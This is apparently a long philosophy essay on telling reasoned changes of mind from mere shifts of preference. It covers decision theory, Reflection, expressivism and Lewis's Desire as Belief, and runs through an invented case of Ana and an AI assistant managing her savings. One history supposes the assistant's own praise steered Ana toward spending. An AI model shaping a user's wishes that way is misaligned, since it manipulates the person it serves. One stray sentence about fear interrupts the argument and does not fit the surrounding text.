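# Telling a reasoned change of mind from a mere change of preference: the philosophers' tests, and which of them an AI assistant could apply

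## Changes of belief, preference and value, and why the difference matters

People change what they believe, what they want and what they care about, and they do not treat all these changes alike. A juror who switches her vote because a witness's dates do not add up has changed her mind for a reason, whereas one who switches because the others want to go home has only given in. Philosophers who work on rational choice, the nature of value and personal autonomy (roughly, governing one's own life) have proposed many criteria for distinguishing such cases. These criteria matter to anyone who has to act on another person's wishes, such as a doctor, an executor or a friend keeping someone's car keys, and recently to software that does the same.

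In an invented case, Ana has an AI assistant that can move money between her accounts. In January she tells it to put aside £300 a month for a house, and to refuse if she ever asks to spend the fund. The second request is a self-binding instruction, meaning one that asks others to disregard certain later instructions from the same person. In June she writes to tell the assistant to stop the payments and pay the fund out to her. She sends this same message, word for word, in each of five possible histories.

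- (A) Ana has learned that the company holding her savings may fail.
- (B) Ana has had a child and now cares about different things. The house has dropped a long way down the list.
- (C) A group has pressed her every day to give up the plan, and has cut her off from her friends.
- (D) Ana is tired and angry tonight.
- (E) For weeks the assistant's own replies have praised the idea of spending the money now.

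Few people would want the assistant to do the same thing in all five cases. If the provider may fail, Ana has a reason to take her money out of that company, but so far no reason to stop wanting a house, so closing the whole plan would follow her instruction without serving her purpose. If she is angry tonight, waiting until morning does little harm. If she has had a child, refusing starts to look like holding her to plans she made as a somewhat different person. With the group and the flattering assistant, the worry is about where the wish came from, and in the second case the assistant has to judge a wish it helped produce.

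The speed, duration and origin of a change don't reliably distinguish these cases. Richard Pettigrew (2021), in *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, describes changes that are gradual or abrupt, lasting or brief, and that start inside the person, outside her, or with her own choice. In one of his examples, a recruit who values self-direction joins the police and slowly adopts his colleagues' conformity. In another, a person means to spend five minutes on social media but, once logged on, wants to spend thirty. Ana's bad evening resembles the social media example, since both wishes will probably pass. But the recruit's change and the one the group brings about in Ana are both gradual and due to the people around them, and most of us would think much worse of the change in Ana.

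### Belief, preference and value

To believe something is to take it to be true, or to give it some degree of probability. Belief revision is a change in either of these in response to evidence or argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences*, by Sven Ove Hansson and Till Grüne-Yanoff, treats a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, in which a particular person ranks one thing above another. It also sets out the standard contrast with belief, which philosophers call direction of fit. A belief that does not match the world is at fault, whereas a desire that does not match it may be in good order, and the person tries to change the world to fit the desire.

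A preference also differs from a choice. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson suggested defining preference by what people choose, which would have removed the difference, but economists have mostly not followed him that far. John Stuart Mill's example of the unsafe bridge shows why the difference matters. A man chooses to cross a bridge that will not hold him, but he does not want to fall into the river. Kalle Grill's *Respect for what?* uses the case to separate respect for the man's choice from respect for his preference, which is his overall ranking of the options, whatever mixture of principle, prudence and impulse went into it. Ana's June message is a choice, so the assistant still has to work out what she prefers.

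Some preferences rest on others. Suppose a friend offers Ana one of two lottery tickets, and she has no reason to favour either. Then she learns that the ticket in the friend's left hand has won, and she wants that one. Her preference for that ticket is new, but she preferred winning tickets to losing ones all along. The new preference is a derived preference, which she holds because of other preferences together with beliefs about the facts. A fundamental preference is one that none of her other preferences grounds or justifies. The usual way to find one is to keep asking why. Ana might say that she chose a savings account because it pays better interest, that she is saving for a house, and that she wants a house because she wants a place of her own. If she truly has no further reason, that last preference is fundamental. The questions have to end somewhere, since a finite mind cannot store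 an endless chain of preferences, and a circular chain justifies nothing.

A preference can have more than one basis. Ana may want a house both because rents are rising and for its own sake, in which case she would still want one after learning that rents were falling. New information can also change a person's fundamental preferences. A sociable man reads in a letter that someone he loved has died, and he loses all taste for company. The news caused the change, but nothing he already wanted, combined with the news, gives him a reason to avoid parties, so his fundamental preferences have changed. Whether a preference is derived depends on what justifies it, so knowing that someone changed after learning something isn't enough to tell which kind of change it was.

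Even with full knowledge of the events, it can be hard to tell whether a fundamental preference has changed. Of the five changes, the birth of Ana's child looks most clearly fundamental, but perhaps she always wanted security for the people she loves. If so, a house served that purpose in January, time at home serves it better in June, and her deeper preference has not changed. Pettigrew gives the example of someone who prefers a rollercoaster to a vintage steam train at twenty, but prefers the train at ninety. The person wanted physical pleasure both times, and only their body changed. He doubts that parenthood fits this pattern, because it is hard to name something the person wanted both before and after. His doubt seems reasonable, though some parents could name it.

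Valuing something involves more than preferring it. Robbie Kubala's *Valuing and Believing Valuable* (2017) starts from the philosopher Samuel Scheffler's account of valuing, which has four conditions. Someone who values opera believes that opera is good. She is prone to certain emotions about it, such as disappointment when bad weather cancels a performance. She feels that those emotions are fitting, and she treats facts about opera as reasons to act. A person can prefer tea to coffee without meeting all four conditions.

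Kubala thinks a person can value something without believing it valuable. His example is Rafael, who considers professional sport a waste of time, with overpaid athletes and invented rivalries that sometimes turn violent. Living in Munich during the 2008 European championship, Rafael starts watching matches in pubs, learns about the German players, and is frustrated when Spain scores in the final. He thinks his frustration is appropriate, but still says no when asked whether following football is a worthy pursuit. By contrast, Andrew Franklin-Hall (2024) argues in *Remaining True to Ourselves* that valuing something typically involves a judgement about what is good or worthwhile for oneself, given one's character and circumstances. He thinks this is why values can overrule other attitudes. For example, a man may notice that he cares a great deal about recognition and decide that he has cared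 about it too much.

The disagreement matters because if a value contains a belief about what is good, someone who gives up a value may be correcting a mistake. If it does not, it is less clear what the mistake would be. A more useful definition here leaves that question open. A person's values are what she holds to be worth caring about, and a value change is a change in either those values or her fundamental preferences. By this definition, Rafael has undergone a value change whether or not he ever comes to think well of football.

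### Where reflection comes in

The contrast between a reasoned change of mind and a mere change of preference conflates two distinctions, one between beliefs and preferences and the other between changes a person has thought about and changes she has not. All four combinations occur.

Beliefs often change without reflection. Someone hears rain on the roof and comes to believe that her washing is getting wet, without weighing the evidence. Melis and Blakey argue that the roots of rationality in belief lie at this unreflective level. They draw on recent work in epistemology, the theory of knowledge, according to which people must sometimes form beliefs rationally without being able to inspect the evidence that supports them. One argument for this is that if every belief needed a prior evaluation of its evidence, that evaluation would need one too, and so on without end. Reflection also doesn't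 always improve beliefs. Hilary Kornblith, whose view appears in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Second Thoughts and the Epistemological Enterprise*, calls reflecting on one's beliefs "a mixed bag". It sometimes helps, sometimes does harm, and sometimes only makes people surer of what they already thought.

Values can change through hard thinking. A man who decides that he has cared too much about recognition has reflected and revised a value. Rafael's change was unreflective. A belief can also change soundly without reflection, as Ana's would have if she glanced at a headline about her savings provider and stopped trusting the company. After the birth, she may have lain awake for weeks thinking about what she wants from the next ten years. It would be odd to call the glance reasoned and the weeks of thought a mere shift in taste just because only the first concerned a fact.

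### Three questions about one change

Someone who wonders whether Ana's change of mind should count may be asking whether the change was rational, whether it is really her own, or whether other people should act on it. Writers on the subject don't always keep these questions separate, and neither do people in ordinary conversation.

The restrictive view, that preferences are open to only limited rational criticism, goes back to David Hume. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on preferences, Humeans allow criticism of preferences that are inconsistent with one another, and of derived preferences that rest on false beliefs, though the latter is arguably just criticism of the beliefs. They hold that a consistent fundamental preference can't be rationally criticized. If Ana's new concerns as a mother are fundamental, a Humean can call them neither a rational improvement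 on her old ones nor a lapse. Opponents reply that some or all preferences are a kind of belief, and so are open to the same criticism as any other belief.

Whether the change is her own is a question about autonomy. John Christman, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003), groups the conditions that philosophers propose for autonomy into two sorts. Competency conditions concern capacities such as clear thinking, self-control and freedom from serious self-deception. Authenticity conditions concern the desires themselves, and whether the person endorses them on reflection or acquired them in an acceptable way. Someone could meet all the competency conditions and still act on a desire that other people planted in her. Ana may be such a case when she is under the group's pressure. She may reason flawlessly from what the group has told her,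 and her change would then be rational given her beliefs, but it would still be doubtful whether the change was her own.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes personal autonomy, the capacity to decide for oneself, from political autonomy, the property of having one's decisions respected by others. David Enoch (2020), in *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I*, gives an example to show that a decision can be rational without others having to respect it. A victim hands his wallet to a threatening robber, even enthusiastically. This is probably the most sensible thing he could do, but it gives the robber no right to the wallet.

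Grill holds that we can fairly criticise how a person formed a preference and still have just as much reason to respect it. He thinks onlookers owe some respect to both choices and preferences, and more to preferences that are informed and coherent. He deals with ordinary false beliefs and weakness of will and sets manipulation aside, so his argument applies much more to Ana's angry evening than to the group. Mill's bridge example also justifies less interference than people sometimes infer from it. Mill let the officer seize the man when there was no time to warn him. Ana's assistant has time, so if the report about her provider is false, the assistant can tell her before anyone considers overruling her.

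Enoch's own account of autonomy has two parts that help with the angry evening. Non-alienation means that a person's life fits her deep commitments, and sovereignty means that she has the last word. Stopping a weak-willed person may bring her life closer to her commitments but deny her the last word. If Ana's deeper commitment is to the house, refusing her tonight would do the same, except that she asked for the refusal herself in January. The dispute is then over whether Ana in January or Ana tonight has the last word.

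Ordinarily the present value takes priority, and Franklin-Hall offers a reason. To take someone's values seriously is to treat them as her judgements about what is best for her, and a later judgement replaces an earlier one. An observer who gave both equal weight would be ignoring that she has made up her mind. This holds even if she drifted away from the old value without deciding to, provided that she could still have thought about what she was leaving behind, because it still makes sense to ask her why she changed. Severe dementia can remove that ability. Franklin-Hall quotes Dennis McKerlie's remark that a patient who can no longer understand her former outlook "did not change her mind, the disease changed her mind." None of Ana's five histories involves such a loss, so on this view her present values start with the advantage in all of them, though an angry evening may not show what those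 values are.

The tests philosophers have proposed fall into six families. Tests of information check whether new facts explain the change, and tests of truth about value check whether it brought the person closer to wanting what is in fact worth wanting. Tests of endorsement check whether she approves of the new desire on reflection. Tests of history examine how the change came about, and tests of persistence examine how long it lasts. The last family concerns whether the earlier or the later self has more authority when they want different things and cannot both be satisfied.

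## Changes explained by new information

The simplest explanation of a change of mind is that the person has learned something. In history A, Ana learns that the company holding her savings may fail, and her June message makes sense given that news and what she already wanted. The test of information compares a person's preference after learning the news with what she earlier preferred on the supposition that the news was true. If the two match, her change is a belief revision. If they differ, the news can't be the whole explanation.

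A conditional attitude is one that someone holds on the supposition that something is true. In *The kinematics of belief and desire*, the decision theorist Bradley (2007) gives the example of a dinner guest who would rather take white wine if his hosts are serving fish and red if they are serving meat. Phoning to ask what they are serving does not change his taste in wine. Once he knows, he should adopt the preference he already had for that menu.

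### From a 2% risk to a 20% risk

Suppose that saving is worth 10 to Ana if the company survives and −50 if it fails, and that cash in hand is worth 4. The unit is arbitrary, since only comparisons matter. To value an uncertain option, decision theorists multiply the worth of each outcome by its probability and add up the results. If the risk of failure is r, saving is worth

10 × (1 − r) − 50 × r = 10 − 60r

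Saving scores higher than cash at a risk of 2%, where it scores 8.8, but lower at 20%, where it scores −2. The two options score the same at 10%, so any news that moves Ana's estimate of the risk past 10% reverses her choice, even though she values every outcome just as she did in January.

Saving with another company that has a 2% risk would still score 8.8, more than cash and far more than leaving the money where it is. She told the assistant in January to refuse, but if anyone had asked her then what to do about a failing company, she would surely have said to get the money out.

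Conditioning is the standard rule for how her 2% should become 20%. Ana adopts, as her new degree of belief, the one she already held on the supposition that what she has learned is true:

q(B) = p(B | A)

Here p stands for Ana's degrees of belief before the news and q for those after it. A is what she has learned, B is anything else she has a view about, and the bar means "given that". Suppose the news is a public warning from the financial regulator. In January Ana would have put the chance of such a warning at 49% if the company was heading for failure, and at 4% if it was not. Since she thought failure 2% likely, she gave a probability of 0.98% to a warning followed by failure and 3.92% to a false alarm. The total probability of a warning was therefore 4.9%, and warnings followed by failure made up a fifth of that. So in January she already put the risk of failure at 20% given a warning.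 Reading the warning only makes this her actual estimate.

Conditioning is correct only if Ana is certain of A and learning A leaves her beliefs given A unchanged. Bradley calls this second condition rigidity. Her preferences must be rigid too. If she preferred cash to saving on the supposition of a warning, she must still prefer it on that supposition after the warning comes. Bradley proves that when conditional preferences are rigid and preferences meet some standard consistency conditions, conditioning describes how a person's beliefs and desires change together. Hansson and Grüne-Yanoff would also like her to keep her other preferences as close as possible to what they were, but conditioning does not require this.

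### Three models of preference change

In *Becker's thesis and three models of preference change* (2009), Bradley compares models that differ in how much they allow to change. The classical conditioning model, just described, explains every change of preference by new information and holds the person's fundamental beliefs and desires fixed.

Real evidence is often shakier than a published warning. Suppose a colleague tells Ana that he thinks he heard something about one, and she comes to believe, with 50% confidence, that the regulator has issued it. Richard Jeffrey, the philosopher who developed the version of decision theory that Bradley uses, proposed a rule for such cases. Divide the possibilities into a set A₁, A₂ and so on, exactly one of which is true. Then

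q(B) = Σᵢ p(B | Aᵢ) × q(Aᵢ)

The new belief in B is the sum of the old beliefs in B given each possibility, each weighted by the new probability of that possibility. Ana's risk estimate was 20% given a warning and about 1.1% given none, so half-believing the rumour gives her an estimate of about 10.5%. Saving now scores 3.7 and cash scores 4, so she slightly prefers the cash. In the Jeffrey conditioning model, a person's prior beliefs can change as well as her information, but her fundamental desires stay fixed. Bradley allows that reflection or deliberation may also cause the shift, so Ana might come to trust the company less just by thinking it over.

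Generalised conditioning lets desires change too. It uses Jeffrey's measure of desirability, which represents how welcome it would be to learn that something is true, with zero for no news at all. If v stands for desirabilities before the change and w for those after it, then

w(X) = Σᵢ [v(X and Aᵢ) − v(Aᵢ) + w(Aᵢ)] × q(Aᵢ | X)

The difference v(X and Aᵢ) − v(Aᵢ) is what X adds once Aᵢ is given. A picnic, for instance, adds more to a day that one already knows will be sunny. The model holds these differences fixed. How much the person now wants X is a weighted sum over the possibilities. Each term is how much she now wants that possibility plus what X adds to it, weighted by how likely the possibility is given X. The model allows for changes in her information, prior beliefs and fundamental desires.

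In this last model, we can identify the changes that come from belief alone by using Bradley's principle that a change in how probable the possibilities are should not alter how desirable they are relative to one another. For example, Bradley would much rather teach an advanced course in decision theory than an introductory course in logic. Hearing which one his head of department plans to give him should not change how strongly he prefers the first. So if only Ana's beliefs have changed, the gaps between the values she puts on the outcomes should be the same in June as in January.

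### One reversal, several explanations

Nobody can see those gaps from a single choice. Ana would send the same message under any of the June rows below.

| | Risk of failure | Saving, if the company survives | Saving, if it fails | Saving overall | Cash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 2% | 10 | −50 | 8.8 | 4 |
| June, after bad news | 20% | 10 | −50 | −2 | 4 |
| June, the house matters less | 2% | 5 | −50 | 3.9 | 4 |
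| June, cash matters more | 2% | 10 | −50 | 8.8 | 9 |

The problem also arises in everyday cases. One of the economists behind *Preference Discovery* had never eaten celeriac and expected to dislike it, but she enjoyed it when she tried it. The paper treats this as a discovery about a taste she already had, and holds that only her beliefs about herself were wrong. But the first few mouthfuls might instead have given her the taste, and that would explain what she buys equally well.

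Offering Ana an account with a safer company would show whether the risk explains her message. In the bad-news row, she would take the account, because saving there scores 8.8 against 4. In the other two June rows, she would still want the cash. If she declined the offer, we still wouldn't know whether she had come to care less about the house or more about the cash.

One can also ask Ana whether she would return to her earlier priorities if the news proved false. Bradley shows that generalised conditioning is reversible as long as no possibility has dropped to probability zero, so a person can change her mind about the evidence and undo the changes that rested on it. Classical conditioning doesn't allow this, because someone who has become certain of something can't come to doubt it by further conditioning. The question therefore suits people who leave some room for error, as most people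 do. If the regulator withdrew its warning, Ana in history A should want to resume saving. In history B there is no report to withdraw, and no correction to the facts would bring back her January priorities now that she has the child.

The test is whether withdrawing the news would be enough by itself to restore the old preference, since a desire can also revert for other reasons. Ana's anger in history D will probably fade by morning, and her wish for the cash with it, but no fact will have turned out false. The result can also depend on when the news is withdrawn. If six months pass before the warning proves mistaken, Ana may have rented a flat and grown fond of it, and then she won't go back even though her original change was purely belief revision.

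### Could all changes be of this kind?

Some economists have hoped to explain changes in behaviour without appealing to changes in taste. Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, compare tastes to the Rocky Mountains, which will be there next year and are the same for everyone. They propose that people ultimately want things more basic than the goods they buy, such as enjoyment of music or social standing, and produce these for themselves from goods, time, skill and knowledge. On their view, when behaviour changes, the economist should look for a change in the cost of producing these things rather than a change in what people want.

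Stigler and Becker explain why someone listens to more and more good music without the usual assumption that her taste for it has grown. Listening has made her a more skilled listener, so she gets more enjoyment from an hour with a string quartet than she used to, and she listens more. Heroin has the opposite effect, because each dose makes later euphoria harder to produce. The user gets less euphoria, but if he is willing to give up only a little of it, he will take more and more heroin to keep it from falling further. Stigler and Becker explain fashion by saying that buyers want social distinction from clothes. A coat confers it only while it is new in a way that others will soon approve of, so someone who drops last year's coat may want the same thing as before, even though the coat looks much the same.

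They concede that this can't be proved directly, and defend it as useful. An economist who says that tastes changed has stopped explaining, whereas one who assumes fixed tastes has to keep looking and may find something testable. For example, they predict that rich countries will pay more attention to fashion than poor ones even if tastes are the same in both. This is a good research habit. It guards against announcing a change of values whenever someone does something surprising, and Ana's assistant could usefully adopt it.

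The thesis is much weaker as a claim that tastes never change. Bradley replies in *Becker's thesis and three models of preference change* that the hidden changes of belief needed to keep tastes fixed may be just as ad hoc as the changes of taste they replace, and no better supported by evidence. In the case of heroin, they look worse supported. The drug acts on the brain, and if preferences are brain states, years of use would probably change at least some of the fundamental ones.

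Dietrich and List (2010), in *Where do preferences come from?*, offer a rival model in which preferences change without any new information. Every option has many properties, but only some of them, the salient ones, motivate a person at a given moment. She also has a fixed ranking of combinations of properties, which Dietrich and List call her weighing relation. She prefers one option to another when its combination of salient properties ranks higher. Suppose that someone choosing a cake ranks sweet and healthy together at the top, then healthy alone, then sweet alone, then neither. With both properties in mind, she prefers a healthy cake that isn't sweet to a sweet, unhealthy one. With only sweetness in mind, she prefers the sweet one. Her preference changes although she has learned nothing about either cake and her weighing relation has stayed the same. In another of their examples, a person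 who has suffered from gallstones starts choosing food by whether it is healthy and stops caring whether it is rich.

A defender of fixed tastes could redescribe each of these cases by dividing the options more finely until some new piece of information appears. Dietrich and List object that this works only under conditions that many real changes don't meet. The person would have to have given some probability beforehand to every outcome that later mattered to her, so none of them could have been new to her. She could never disagree with her own future choices, yet a man struggling with alcohol may stay out of a bar because he foresees that he will be tempted to drink once inside. And since learning only rules possibilities out, someone whose preferences switch back and forth with her surroundings would need an enormous stock of ever finer possibilities to learn about, which nobody plausibly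 has.

I find nothing comparable to fear on the other side.

Dietrich and List's model is limited, though, because its weighing relation never changes. It cannot explain a case in which Ana knew all along that a house would leave less money for family life, kept this in mind, and simply gives it more weight now that she has a child. Dietrich and List also allow that one may read the weighing relation as a deeper, stable preference, in which case the person's fundamental preferences have not changed. Their model fits Ana's angry evening better, because tonight she can think only about the tedium of saving, and tomorrow she will think about the house again.

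### News that changes people without giving them a reason

The sociable man who lost all taste for company after the letter about a loved one's death did learn something. To apply the test, we ask what he would have said before the letter came if asked to suppose that this person had died. He may well have expected to want his friends around him. If so, his conditional preference was not rigid, and the letter changed him through something other than the information it contained.

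In Bradley's examples, a person learns what too much alcohol does by drinking it, or learns that there is a snake in the house by stepping on it. The experience is likely to change her other attitudes too, but not because the fact she learned supports those changes. Conditioning describes only the rational effects of learning, which are those that follow from what she learned together with what she already believed and wanted.

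Bradley defines a conditional attitude as the person's present attitude on a supposition, which can differ from the attitude he will have if the supposition comes true. Asking the man "What would you want if she died?" might therefore have produced only a forecast, such as the correct prediction that he would stop going out. The same ambiguity affects Ana. In January she might have said, with regret, that with a child she would probably lose interest in the house. Or she might have said that if she had a child, the money should go to the child. Only the second answer would make her June message a belief revision.

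The question about going back can also mislead. If the man learned that the letter was mistaken and the woman was alive, he might be at parties again within a week, even though the news had never given him a reason to lose his taste for company. So a yes to that question is evidence of belief revision but doesn't prove it.

A change can also fail the test and still be a response to the facts. Bradley once learned that a magpie with young in the nest may dive-bomb an intruder. This changed what he expected of a magpie if it had young, but gave him no reason to change his view of how many magpies have young. Similarly, suppose Ana had always assumed that a public scheme would refund her if the company failed, and in June she reads that the scheme does not cover her account. In January she would have been content to keep her money there even supposing the company would fail, and now she would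 not. Her conditional preference has changed, but only because she learned a fact. The remedy is to ask about a more exact supposition, that the company fails and she gets no refund. On that supposition, she would have wanted her money out all along.

There is no general rule for how exact the supposition has to be. In *Radical probabilism and Bayesian conditioning* (2005), Bradley argues that rigidity can fail whenever a change of belief is itself evidence about what depends on what. For example, someone who hears that an acquaintance plans to take the bus to an appointment may infer that the acquaintance knows the bus is reliable, and so think the acquaintance less likely to be late if he takes it. Bradley concludes that the forms of conditioning are tools for judgement, not rules of inference. The test of information therefore requires someone to decide what a person learned before judging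 whether it explains her change, and people often can't list everything they have learned.

### When a new belief deserves no trust

The test of information does not examine the new belief itself. In history C, the group might tell Ana every day that people who buy houses end up lonely and in debt. If she came to believe this, her June message would follow. Had she believed it in January, she would not have wanted a house then either, so the change passes the test. History E could also pass, if the assistant's praise has raised her estimate of how much she would enjoy spending the money. Stigler and Becker treat advertising in the same way. An advertisement leads the consumer to believe, correctly or incorrectly, that a product will give her more of what she already wanted, and her tastes stay the same. That may be good economics, but when someone else has supplied the beliefs, passing this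 test is weak evidence of a reasoned change of mind.

One might hope that belief, at least, takes care of itself, so that a later belief always deserves more trust than an earlier one. Bas van Fraassen's Reflection principle comes close to this idea. It requires a person's present degree of belief in something, on the supposition that she will later believe it to degree x, to be x:

p_now(B | p_later(B) = x) = x

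If Ana is sure that tomorrow she will put the risk of failure at 20%, she should put it at 20% today. If she thinks tomorrow's figure is equally likely to be 2% or 20%, today's should be the average, 11%.

*Reflections on reflection* (1994) recounts that van Fraassen supported the principle with a diachronic Dutch book argument. Such an argument describes a series of bets, made at different times, that each look fair to the person when she makes them but together guarantee her a loss. Suppose Ana puts the risk of the company failing at 2% today but knows that she will put it at 20% tomorrow. A ticket pays £100 if the company fails. Today she considers £2 a fair price and sells a ticket to a bookmaker. Tomorrow she considers £20 fair and buys it back, so she loses £18 whether or not the company fails. A similar argument supports conditioning itself.

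David Christensen replies with an example in which you have taken a drug that you know will make you certain, an hour from now, that you can fly. Under Reflection, you should be certain of it already, which is absurd. You should disregard the later belief because you know the drug will cause it. Your present beliefs are rational, even though a bookmaker could take money from you by trading with you before and after the drug takes effect. That possible loss shows only that you expect to become unreliable.

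*Distorted Reflection* (Briggs 2009) argues that a person should obey Reflection only if she is certain that she will form her later beliefs by conditioning on true evidence. The drug and forgetting both violate the requirement to condition. Forged accounts violate the requirement of truth, because someone who reads them may reason impeccably and still end up with a belief she had no reason to adopt in advance. Few people can be certain of meeting both requirements, but Briggs adds that a person who is nearly certain should come close to obeying Reflection.

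Van Fraassen continued to accept Reflection. Van Fraassen (1995) says that the critics' examples mostly resemble the story of Ulysses, who foresaw that the sirens' song would disorder his mind, and defends a more general principle without relying on Dutch books. Beardman (2013) reports a general consensus that Reflection, as a principle about which beliefs have authority, does not apply to people whose thinking is less than ideal. Beardman agrees and suggests that the principle is really about what someone does in avowing a belief. The consensus is the part that matters for deciding which changes of mind to trust, because everyone's thinking is less than ideal.

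Suppose that in January Ana foresees two ways she could become convinced by June that she should close the fund. An honest audit of the company might persuade her, or the group might persuade her after keeping her from her friends for months. If she expects the audit to persuade her, she should start to doubt the company now. Expecting the group to persuade her gives her no reason to think any worse of her plan, but some reason to stay away from the group. Her conviction could be exactly the same in both cases, so she can only tell whether to trust it by considering how she would come to hold it.

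## Whether a change of values can be a change of belief about what is good

The test of information counts the change in history B, where Ana has had a child, as a change in her fundamental preferences. But suppose Ana says in June that she used to think owning a house mattered more than almost anything, and that she was wrong. If she is reporting a belief about what is good, and such beliefs can be true or false, then she has revised a belief after all, and the revision may be a discovery or a mistake. If she is expressing an attitude, there may be nothing for her to discover. Her June values could then be judged better only by some other standard, such as how well her attitudes fit together or whether they would last if she knew more.

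Whether a change of values can be a change of belief about what is good depends on metaethics, the study of what people are doing when they call things good or right. *Against the taste model* (Griffin 2012) contrasts two accounts of how desire relates to value. On the perception model, people recognise that something is valuable and desire it for that reason. On the taste model, people come to desire certain things because of the kind of creatures they are, and those things become valuable by being desired.

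A preference for tea over coffee fits the taste model, since nobody works out the merits of tea before starting to like it. Ana's concern for her child fits the model badly. She wouldn't say that the child's welfare matters because she happens to want it, and she would think that a parent who didn't want it was missing something. This supports the perception model, though a strong enough attitude might produce the same conviction.

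### Value as something people can be right about

Cognitivists hold that judgements about what is good, or about what there is reason to do, are beliefs. Gibbard (2009) opposes this view but states it fairly in *Evolving Moral Knowledge*. He cites the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who thinks that when two people disagree about whether something is a reason, the answer is something one can assert and believe, and that can be true.

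The best evidence for cognitivism is how people deliberate. When Ana wonders whether time with her child is worth more than a house, she could know exactly what she wants and still worry that she is getting it wrong. If cognitivists are right, that worry makes sense. Timothy Williamson defends a strong version of cognitivism in *Good as Usual* (2025). According to Clarke-Doane's *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual* (2026), Williamson holds that talk about what people ought to do often expresses truths that don't depend on anyone's mind, and that people know many of them.

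Gibbard questions how anyone could know facts about value that no science can describe. Natural selection shaped human minds to leave descendants, and it is hard to see why that would equip them to detect such facts. Defenders reply that mathematics isn't an empirical science either. Gibbard answers that elementary arithmetic is bound up with tasks like counting pebbles, so it is easy to see why it is useful to evolved creatures. Clarke-Doane has a different objection, that knowing a fact about what one ought to do does not settle what to do. Ana could accept that she ought to keep saving and still have to decide whether to do it.

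### Value as an attitude

Expressivists explain words like "good" and "wrong" by the states of mind that people use them to express. In A. J. Ayer's early version, calling something wrong is roughly like booing it. Since a boo can't be mistaken, this view seems to rule out moral improvement. Simon Blackburn and Allan Gibbard have both tried to show how expressivism can allow for it.

For Gibbard, believing that one must leave at noon is roughly planning to leave at noon. In his broad sense of "plan", a binge drinker can plan to avoid liquor on Saturday while knowing that he will drink. Some judgements, such as "either it's not yet noon or I must leave now", don't contain a definite plan. Accepting this one means ruling out thinking that noon has come while rejecting the plan to leave. Gibbard therefore treats value judgements as restrictions on which factual beliefs and plans a person may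 combine. People can agree or disagree with a restriction, and in his view calling one true is just agreeing with it. So Ana can say in June that her January judgement was false, and mean it, without supposing that there are special facts about value.

But Ana could say the same in history C, after months of pressure from the group, so disagreeing with one's earlier self isn't enough for improvement. Blackburn's account, which Bex-Priestley (2018) discusses in *Error and the Limits of Quasi-Realism*, starts with qualities that a person admires in how opinions are formed, such as information, sensitivity, maturity, imagination and coherence. She can see that other people hold bad opinions because they lack these qualities, and she has no grounds for thinking she is an exception. To worry that one of her values is mistaken is to worry that she would give it up if she had more of these qualities.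 She examines it by relying on other values that she isn't questioning, much as sailors at sea repair one part of a boat while standing on another.

This standard distinguishes two of Ana's histories. If caring for a baby has given her a more vivid idea of what the next ten years could be like, her values have changed through something she admires. If the group has cut her off from her friends, she has lost access to information and other people's views, so she has reason to distrust her new values.

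Egan, in *Quasi-realism and fundamental moral error*, argues that Blackburn's account fails for the deepest mistakes. A value is stable if it would survive every change that its holder regards as an improvement. An imagined Caligula who is perfectly coherent could have a stable value in favor of torture, and most people would say that value is wrong. Yet someone who accepts Blackburn's account seems unable to suspect that one of her own stable values is wrong, because the account counts her value as mistaken only if some improvement would overturn it. She would therefore have a guarantee against a kind of error that other people can make.

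Blackburn replies that he always meant that a true value has to survive real improvements, not just whatever its holder regards as improvements. Bex-Priestley thinks this still doesn't explain what state of mind someone is in when she thinks "I might be stably mistaken". He concludes that expressivists can't coherently think it, and that they can accept this. Someone still has to decide what counts as an improvement. Caligula's values pass the test by his own standards, and anyone who says they fail is using different standards. Cognitivists believe there is a fact about who is right, but they too can rely only on their own judgement to find it.

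### Lewis's argument against Desire as Belief

If values are beliefs, a rational person's desires should presumably follow her beliefs about what is good. David Lewis argued that this conflicts with decision theory. He sided with Hume, who held that desires move people to act and beliefs only guide them. In *Desire as belief*, first published in 1988, Lewis (1999) imagines a department choosing between two job candidates. One is your affable old friend. The other is thoroughly unpleasant but slightly better at philosophy, and you vote for him because you believe it would be good to appoint him. An opponent of Hume would say that your belief overcame all your desires, but Lewis thinks you were moved by another desire, to hire the best candidate, even though you feel no warmth about it.

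The thesis he attacked, Desire as Belief, puts the opponent's view into numbers. On a scale from 0 to 1, a rational person's desire for A equals her credence, or degree of belief, that A is good:

V(A) = P(A is good)

Lewis also assumed invariance, the principle that learning that A is true doesn't change how much a person desires it. The principle has some appeal, since how good a house would be for Ana doesn't seem to depend on whether she is going to get one. If V_A stands for her desires after learning A, then

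V_A(A) = V(A)

If the thesis holds both before and after she learns A, the two equations together imply

P(A is good) = P(A is good | A)

So learning whether A is true can't change how likely she thinks it is that A is good. *Desire, Expectation, and Invariance* (Bradley and Stefánsson 2016) shows why a rational person can't guarantee this independence. Let A be "Ana buys the house". Ana thinks there is a 50% chance that she will buy it and a 50% chance that buying it would be good, and she treats the two as independent. Then a friend she trusts completely tells her that at least one of the two is true, without saying which.

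| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| She buys it, and that is good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| She buys it, and that is not good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| She doesn't buy it, but buying would be good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| She doesn't buy it, and buying would not be good | 1/4 | 0 |
| Credence that buying is good | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| The same credence, given that she buys | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The thesis implies that Ana's desire for the house must now be 2/3. If she then learned that she will buy it, her credence that buying is good would fall to 1/2, and her desire would have to fall with it, which would violate invariance. Ana has only conditioned on what she heard, so we must reject either the thesis or invariance, and Lewis rejected the thesis.

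The friend's message is odd because it mixes fact and value. Bradley and List (2009), in *Desire-as-belief revisited*, show that the thesis and invariance can both hold if a person's beliefs about plain facts are independent of her beliefs about value, and she learns only plain facts. This seems a serious drawback, because on that model nothing Ana observed in her first months as a mother could change her views on purely evaluative questions, yet many people would cite that kind of experience as their reason for changing such views.

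Bradley and Stefánsson reject invariance instead. On Jeffrey's measure of desirability, which Lewis used, news of something already certain is worth zero. Suppose Ana has applied for a job and thinks her chances are even. News that she got it would be worth 10, and news that she didn't would be worth −10. By evening she is 90% sure she got it. The two values, weighted by their probabilities, must still average zero, so if the gap between them stays at 20, the good news is now worth only 2 and the bad news −18. Once she is certain she got the job, news that she did is worth nothing. Her desire in Jeffrey's sense has vanished, though she still thinks having the job is better than missing it by the same amount.

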